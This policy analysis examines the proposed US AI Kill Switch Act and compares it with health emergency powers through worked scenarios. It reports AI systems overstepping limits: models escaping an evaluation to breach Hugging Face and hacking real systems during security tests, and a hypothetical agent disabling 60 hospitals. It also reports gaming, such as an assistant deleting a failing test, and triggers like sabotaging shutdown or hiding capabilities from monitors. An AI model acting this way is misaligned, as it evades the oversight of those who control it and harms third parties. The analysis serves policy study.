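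The bill seems not to cover two kinds of model. A developer that uses a model only internally does not offer it to anyone else, so the unreleased OpenAI model would probably not have counted. Ted Lieu told CNBC that the bill would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He said that once a company has released such a model, it cannot fix the copies people have downloaded. The same problem would arise if a thief copied a closed model, since the Secretary's order binds only the covered company.

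### What counts as an incident

Any of these four events would count, provided it happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
2. Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of what it can do, intends or has done from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
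4. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires harm, so the Secretary could act after a model hid something from its monitors but before anyone got hurt. This makes the bill less backward-looking than the words "has occurred" suggest.

The fourth is by far the broadest. The bill gives examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gains access to its own weights, but it introduces them with "including", so they do not limit the definition. A programming assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the error has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended, and the Secretary could call that a covered incident. A court would probably reject a full shutdown over a deleted test as disproportionate, but a Secretary who already wanted to act against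 a company could probably find some minor incident to cite.

Deliberate misuse fits the definition less well. If a terrorist used a model to plan an attack that killed 50 people, the terrorist intended the model's conduct but the developer did not. The bill does not define "operator", so it is unclear whether the terrorist would count as one. The developer could also argue that the terrorist, not the model, caused the deaths. Congress could settle this by adding a separate trigger for serious harm that a model substantially helped someone cause.

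### What follows an order

The company would have to comply first and argue afterwards.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Company preserves the model's weights and operating records, tells users about the order as far as practicable, and confirms that it has complied | "As soon as practicable" |
| DHS verifies compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review | No deadline |
| DHS reports to Congress on its finding, the actions it ordered and the company | No deadline |
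| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider; the order stays in force | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary decides; silence counts as a refusal | 5 days after the request |
| Company asks the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order | 60 days after the order |

The Secretary who issued the order would also hear the request to reconsider it, through the same director, so the court is the only independent check. The bill sets no standard for the court's review, so judges would probably apply the ordinary test for agency decisions and ask whether the finding was arbitrary or exceeded the statute. That review would give a company much more protection than Anthropic had under export-control law in June.

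The AI Kill Switch Act does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons or publish the finding, and it exempts confidential material that companies submit from public records laws. The bill lets only the company under the order request review, which excludes a hospital that depends on the system or a customer like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order.

DHS could demand documents and testimony by subpoena. It could fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the larger fine would be ruinous. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about a seventh of daily revenue. DHS would have to hold a hearing before imposing any fine, which would make fines slow, but it could also ask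 the Attorney General to seek a court order.

The AI Kill Switch Act's grace period for technical defects could undermine its emergency shutdown orders. A "technical defect" that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a faulty report, but the bill makes no exception for emergency orders, so a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency could claim the same 30 days.

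### A model that escapes a test

There is a good reason to exclude tests from the shutdown finding. Developers deliberately provoke dangerous behavior in tests, and if a simulated act of sabotage could lead to a real shutdown, they would have an incentive to test less.

The difficulty comes when a model being tested acts outside the test environment. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach "occurred during an internal evaluation" that had prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks. Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power, and CyberScoop made the same criticism.

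DHS could argue that the red-teaming exclusion stopped applying when the models got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's production systems were not part of one. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define, and OpenAI could say that its evaluation was still running when the models reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's reading fits the bill's wording slightly better. Even if DHS won that argument, it would still have to show that the bill applied to the unreleased model.

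The exclusion also affects reporting. A company must report a covered incident to DHS within 15 days of learning about it, but would not have to report an escape from a test if the definition excludes it. By early August, models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests. Lieu cited such hacks as a reason to pass the bill this year, although the bill's definition of a covered incident may exclude them.

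Congress could fix this in one sentence, by ending the exclusion as soon as a model affects a computer system whose owner has not agreed to take part in the test.

### Acting before an incident

Supporters have described a broader power than the bill contains. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Lieu told CNBC that if a finished model "might have" a catastrophic risk, the company or the government must be able to shut it down.

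The bill uses the words "credible risk" in its instructions for CISA's rules on what companies must be able to do. CISA must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system, disable one of its abilities, or move users to an earlier version, among other measures, when there is evidence of such a risk. The Secretary, however, can give orders only after an incident has occurred.

The bill would therefore not have authorized the June order against Anthropic, one of the two events its sponsors said it addressed, because nobody had reported deaths, heavy damage or a model out of control. A Secretary in the same position would have to wait or leave Commerce to send another export letter. The bill does not limit export controls. A material threat determination, by contrast, does not require an attack.

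### Missing terms

An order would last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside, and the Secretary would have no duty to reconsider it once the company had fixed the fault. Even a section 319 declaration, which restricts nobody, lapses after 90 days unless renewed.

The bill also provides no money, so CISA would have to use its existing budget to write rules every year, investigate incidents, and inspect companies whose technology few outsiders understand.

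The Act would not give a company that obeyed an order immunity from its customers' lawsuits. Courts often excuse a business for breaking a contract when a government order left it no choice, so the lack of immunity matters less when a company is clearly ordered to shut down than when it acts before the order arrives, which is when speed would help most.

The bill also requires a shutdown order to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, but does not require the Secretary to weigh the harm the shutdown would do. CISA must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the bill does not repeat that duty for emergency orders, which might give hospitals or power companies only minutes to switch to an alternative.

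### Support and opposition

The bill's supporters include the AI Policy Network, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI, which all campaign for safeguards on advanced AI. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that reliable controls would help companies sell AI for riskier uses, much as brakes let cars go fast. The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to keep a shutdown capability. As the sponsors describe it, the question was about what companies must be able to do, so it is weak evidence that voters support letting a Cabinet secretary order a shutdown.

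CyberScoop mainly objects that a mandatory shutdown mechanism is a built-in weakness. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the next year. By the same logic, an attacker who took control of an AI system's off switch could disable every bank or water company that relied on the system.

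The comparison is only partly convincing. The bill leaves the switch with the developer and gives the government no direct access. Developers that run models on servers they control can already turn them off, as Anthropic did in June. The risk would grow if CISA required new remote controls inside products that customers run themselves, so it would depend more on CISA's rules than on the bill's text.

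The Next Web reported fears that the power could become a political weapon, since the administration that would hold it had already blacklisted Anthropic. The requirement for an incident and the right to go to court would make such abuse harder than it is under export law, though the loose definition of loss of control weakens that protection somewhat. Foreign customers have a related concern. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch", according to the Politico article in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. A law with that name would make their job harder.

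### The bill's prospects

Congress lists the bill as H.R. 9917. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. That leaves little time, but his position is improving because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November and will control the House from January.

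The bill also competes for attention with the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, which covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding their own requirements in those areas. Lieu opposes federal standards that stop states from setting stricter ones. Trahan released a revised outline on 19 November that would keep stronger state laws, which may make a combined bill easier to negotiate. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

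### Amodei's proposal to control training

Lieu told CNBC that his bill would not slow companies' development of their models. Dario Amodei, whose company was affected by the June order, wants the government to intervene during development. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June, two days before Lutnick's letter, that he had called for mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

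On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a general pause in AI development as "infeasible and undesirable".

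An official using such a power would not need a covered incident, and could stop a dangerous model before there was a copy to steal or misuse. But the official would have to predict what a partly trained model will be able to do, and this weaker evidence is a good reason to require a larger potential harm. A confidential Anthropic draft from October, described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), would allow the government to block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Lieu's bill sets its damage figure at $100 million, but for harm that has already happened.

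Anthropic has begun to delay some of its own work voluntarily. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. These steps show that short delays are possible, but not that a company would accept a longer one imposed by an official it disagreed with. Anthropic can also abandon a voluntary wait whenever a rival gets ahead.

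Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law. Anthropic (2026) had taken the same position in its June policy framework. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", agreed with Amodei on this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). This liability rule would not settle whether a developer owes its customers anything for obeying a shutdown order.

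### Shutting down data centres

A proposed UK amendment concerns the shutdown of data centres. Such a power could reach copies of a model that the developer does not control, including stolen models and the open-weight ones that Lieu's bill leaves out. Officials would first have to find out which data centres were running the model, and closing a whole site would also cut off unrelated customers.

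## A worked AI emergency under each procedure

The table compares the AI Kill Switch Act with the June 2026 Commerce letter and the four health findings.

| | Section 319 | EUA chain | PREP Act | Material threat (BioShield) | Commerce letter | Kill Switch bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | HHS Secretary | DHS, Defense or HHS Secretary, then HHS Secretary, then FDA | HHS Secretary | DHS Secretary, then HHS Secretary | Commerce Secretary | DHS Secretary |
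| Standard of proof | None stated | "Reasonable to believe" that a product "may be effective" | At least a "credible risk" of an emergency | A threat serious enough to affect national security | An unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | None stated |
| Must harm have occurred? | No, but an emergency must exist | No | No | No | No | No, but an incident must have occurred |
| Published reasons | None required | For FDA's decision on each product | Report to Congress within 30 days | None; the assessments are secret | None | None required |
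| Expiry | 90 days, renewable | No fixed date | Date set in the declaration | None | None | None |
| Court review | Possible, but few people can sue | Very limited | Barred, except over what the immunity covers | Few people could sue | Mainly whether the order exceeded the law | Appeals court, if the company asks |
| Money | A fund holding $56,508 | None | Compensation, if Congress pays for it | Yearly purchasing budget | None | None |
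| Powers | Grants, staffing, waived rules | Permission for unapproved products | Immunity from most lawsuits | Purchase of countermeasures | Export licence requirement | Suspension of accounts, or full shutdown |

In all six procedures a Cabinet secretary makes the main finding, and none of the laws sets a numerical threshold for how likely the harm must be. The procedures differ most in how they limit the official. The Commerce letter and the Kill Switch bill can take a product away from its maker, but neither sets an end date, requires the official to publish reasons, or provides money for an investigation.

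### One emergency in three versions

Suppose an American company has built a very capable AI model. It could prove dangerous in a test, it could be damaging hospitals already, or its weights could be available for anyone to download. Assume that Congress has passed the Kill Switch bill as introduced, that the company meets its revenue test, and that three more laws copy the structure of the health procedures:

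- **Section 319 rules:** the DHS Secretary may find that an AI emergency exists. This opens grants, temporary hiring and quick surveys for 90 days.
- **EUA rules:** the DHS Secretary determines that a hazard exists or has significant potential to arise. The Commerce Secretary declares which kinds of order it justifies. CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre, then decides whether to impose one on a particular model, and publishes its reasons.
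- **BioShield rules:** the DHS Secretary finds that an AI capability is a material threat, and CISA buys defences against it.

The times below are estimates. Officials completed all three EUA steps for the mpox vaccine in one day, and Commerce acted against Anthropic just over a day after Amazon's warning, so officials who start with no findings would realistically need at least a day.

### Dangerous results in a test

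On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence of this kind in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In its tests, two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help in every run that finished. The network had stronger security than the one AISI had used in April, and its builders had not deliberately included a way to break in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

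The test had limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The security company Irregular got less alarming results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the "Elite" class. If an official cited AISI's result, the developer's lawyers could cite Irregular's in reply.

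| Rules | Who signs | Evidence | When | What officials could order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 319 | DHS Secretary | No minimum | Day 1 | Grants for software repairs, temporary staff, surveys of hospitals and banks |
| EUA | DHS and Commerce Secretaries, then CAISI | Tests of the model with its safeguards on | Day 1 for the Secretaries, about day 10 for CAISI | Identity checks, stricter limits on hacking requests, a pause on new users |
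| BioShield | DHS Secretary, then CISA | What a capable attacker could do with the model | One or two months, then contracts | Purchase of defences |
| Kill Switch bill | Nobody | An incident outside testing | Not available | Nothing |

AISI's result fits the BioShield rules best, because a material threat finding concerns what an attacker could do rather than how likely an attack is. It would also satisfy the EUA rules, under which the two Secretaries need only find a significant potential for harm.

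CAISI would need to know more before restricting the model, especially how often someone could get past the safeguards. OpenAI reported that in its own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one request in 12 for other safeguards to catch. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. On this evidence, CAISI could reasonably require such limits, but a shutdown would be hard to justify.

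The developer may know of the danger before officials do. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model would reach that level. It released the model on 3 September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*), 89 days before AISI published its results. If officials had waited for AISI's report before making an early finding, the public would already have been using the model for almost three months.

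Officials can also issue a warning without making any finding. Constantin reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now.

### An attack in progress

Suppose a billing company is using an AI agent running on the model to clear a backlog of insurance claims. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, the agent breaks into a software supplier to get missing records and disables the systems of 60 hospitals. Nobody intended this. The hospitals call CISA at 9 a.m., and by noon the supplier has traced the traffic to the developer's servers.

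| Rules | Who signs | Evidence | When | What officials could order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 319 | DHS Secretary | Reports from hospitals | Monday afternoon | Emergency staff and grants |
| EUA | CAISI alone if the Secretaries signed earlier; otherwise all three | Logs connecting the model with the attack | Monday afternoon, or Tuesday to Wednesday without the earlier findings | Suspension of agents or of the whole model, with exceptions for hospitals |
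| BioShield | Nobody, if the threat finding already exists | The earlier finding | Monday for supplies already bought, months for new ones | Delivery of backup systems |
| Kill Switch bill | DHS Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Signs of a covered incident | Monday evening | Suspension of the account, removal of all users, or shutdown |

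The bill is strongest here, but the Secretary would have to choose the trigger carefully. By Monday evening nobody could show that the damage had reached $100 million or that the attack had killed 10 patients. The Secretary would probably rely instead on the loss-of-control trigger, because the agent pursued a goal that neither the developer nor the billing company intended. That argument would be weaker if criminals had directed the attack.

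If the Secretary signed at 6 p.m. on Monday, the company would have until 6 p.m. on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration. The Secretary could then take until the following Monday to answer, with the order in force throughout.

The proportionate order would probably suspend the billing company's account, which would stop this attack without affecting other customers. A full shutdown would make sense only if other agents were doing the same thing or the developer could not tell which accounts were responsible. A cooperative developer could suspend the account within minutes of a phone call, so the legal power would matter mainly if the developer disputed the evidence or refused.

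Reporting laws might not produce that call in time. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares several deadlines. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that found the attack in its logs at noon on Monday could report it at noon on Tuesday, 34 hours after the attack began, and still meet California's deadline. The Kill Switch bill's deadline is 15 days.

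### Weights that anyone can download

In the last version of the scenario, the developer published the model's weights in November, before anyone had tested its hacking skills. Thousands of people now have copies, and anyone with enough computing power could use one in an attack, though nobody has yet.

This scenario may not be far off. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, someone could release an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. That estimate may be too early, since AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

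| Rules | Who signs | Evidence | When | What officials could order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 319 | DHS Secretary | Tests of a downloaded copy | Day 1 | Grants, temporary staff, surveys |
| EUA | DHS and Commerce Secretaries, then CAISI | The same tests | Days 2 to 5 | Removal from American websites and cloud services |
| BioShield | DHS Secretary, then CISA | The same tests | Weeks, then months for delivery | Purchase of defences |
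| Kill Switch bill | DHS Secretary, if an incident occurs | A covered incident | After the incident | Closure of the developer's own service |

Removing the model from well-known websites would inconvenience a casual criminal but not a foreign intelligence service. The Kill Switch bill would not help much either, because an order under it would bind only the developer. If a thief had posted the weights of a closed model, shutting down the developer's service might make things worse, because hospitals that used the model to find their own security weaknesses would lose it while the thief kept a copy.

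The BioShield rules suit this version best. Software repairs take time, so a finding made when a closed model first showed the ability would give CISA a head start, as DHS's early finding on Ebola did for FDA. The EUA procedure could also return to its original purpose of permitting remedies. For instance, officials could let a medical device maker install an urgent software repair before completing the usual checks.

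### Who holds the evidence

Health agencies collect much of their own evidence. No one owns the virus in a patient's sample, so CDC can test it without an owner's permission. But officials who want evidence about a hosted AI model usually need its developer's cooperation.

Two reviews by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, show how much a review depends on the terms of access. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling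 out misalignment".

METR had much better access in November, when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that the redactions affected its conclusions and describe the important ones in general terms, but readers could not check the evidence itself.

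METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what the evidence meant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. A law that gave officials full access would therefore not settle every dispute.

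A developer may not know what its own records contain. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the models had broken into real systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found more transcripts that the search had missed, including one of a similar break-in from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The January incident seems to have gone unnoticed for seven months, until an outsider's request led to its discovery, and nothing suggests that Anthropic hid it.

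AISI's tests show that a government can produce some of the evidence itself, though AISI presumably needed OpenAI's help to test the models with their safeguards off. Officials depend least on the developer when the weights are public, because they can download the model and test it without permission, but by then attackers can download it too.

### Owners and copies

Unlike a finding about a virus, a finding about a hosted model can reduce its owner's sales, which gives the owner a reason to withhold evidence, sue and lobby. But the owner can also switch off every hosted copy, as Anthropic did within five hours in June, whereas health officials have no equivalent way to stop influenza.

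Before a model's weights are published or stolen, a single order can reach every copy. Afterward, the model spreads somewhat like a virus, except that an unused copy can sit on a disk for years and still work as well. Computer networks also don't become immune as people can after an infection, and they become safer only when someone repairs them. The time just before release or theft therefore matters more than almost any moment in an epidemic, because it is the last chance to give an order that reaches every copy.

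*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, recommended that governments help protect model weights. An official's power to shut down a hosted model is effective only while the model's weights remain secure.

### Triggers and the capacity to act

Researchers had pointed out several of these problems before 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the US government would cope with three emergencies: an AI system escaping control, a foreign power stealing a model's weights, and users getting past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It recommended placing auditors inside AI companies, creating an emergency unit, agreeing on triggers in advance and holding regular drills.

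They also wanted a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize AI emergencies. Two years later, Amazon took its warning about Fable 5 to the Treasury Secretary instead.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reported on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants acted as the National Security Council's senior committee during an AI crisis. Another RAND paper, from October 2025, argued that governments should plan for losing control of an AI system and outlined how to start.

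The choice of trigger decides whether any plan comes into use. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Their list includes whether AI caused the incident, how severe and reversible the harm is, and whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones. Three events would require immediate escalation even if nobody had been hurt:

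- a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- someone removes a model's weights without permission
- the developer loses control of the model

The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents and found that five warranted a full response and two an alert. They ruled out the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a case in which people had failed to pass on a credible warning. The trial is useful but small, and the researchers chose the incidents and made the judgments themselves.

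Gomez and colleagues' criticism of existing laws applies to the downloadable model. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. A developer could detect a theft and have no duty under that provision to report it until someone had used the copy to cause such harm. Gomez and colleagues think officials should act before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the source of the danger and the damage.

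Stolen weights would probably meet all three conditions. AISI's test results would not clearly meet the likelihood condition, since they show that a model can break into a network but not that anyone could make the public version do it. This supports restrictions such as identity checks more than a shutdown.

Gomez and colleagues also warn against thresholds that depend on data nobody has. The Kill Switch bill's $100 million threshold would have this problem during the hospital attack, because the developer could see what its model was doing but not the resulting losses, and each hospital would know only its own losses.

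A good trigger does little good if officials cannot respond. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis, such as containing a model or coordinating with allies. The researchers had time to rate 13 of these against a range of scenarios, and concluded that governments would have to prepare all but one in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap could defeat the response. Cyberattacks looked more manageable, because existing agencies could do part of the work.

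The paper presents these results as tentative, since no more than two people rated each item. But the conclusion about preparation is plausible. In the hospital attack, CISA already knows how to help a hospital rebuild its network, but CAISI would need more than an afternoon to learn to read the developer's logs. As an easy first step, Mengesha and colleagues suggest deciding before a crisis which institution would lead. They do not propose triggers, so their work complements that of Gomez and colleagues.

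### The danger of abuse

Many people would object to giving any official these powers. A few companies run models that millions of people use for work, research and private questions. An official who can switch off a model can punish a company for its politics, favour a competitor, or silence a service before an election. The official could also win concessions from a company just by threatening an order.

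Emergency powers also tend to last, as the opioid declaration has. The concern about punishment is concrete, since a judge has already ruled against the government's blacklisting of Anthropic. Court review might come too late to stop a company's customers from leaving.

Some of the strongest supporters of a shutdown capability accept part of this objection. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want countries to build a shared "off switch" for dangerous AI development because they think advanced AI could cause human extinction. But they see a medium risk that their plan would lock in a harmful political order, such as a lasting global dictatorship. They rate this risk as medium under light regulation too, and as high under a US government project to dominate AI.

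Supporters of a statute reply that officials who lack a suitable power will improvise one, as Lutnick did with export law and CDC did with quarantine law. Frightened officials will probably do something similar in the next emergency, so refusing to pass a law does not keep them from acting against AI companies. A statute could at least specify what evidence they need, how much time they have and which court hears the case.

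The reply is persuasive about what officials will do, but it does not show that a new law would reduce abuse. Improvised orders are legally weak, which protects their targets. That weakness ended CDC's eviction ban and left Lutnick's order open to a serious challenge. An official acting in bad faith under a clear shutdown law would be harder to stop. The Kill Switch bill would also leave export controls in place, so an official who could not prove a covered incident could still send a letter like Lutnick's. The argument from improvisation therefore supports only a law that replaces such orders as well as creating a new power.
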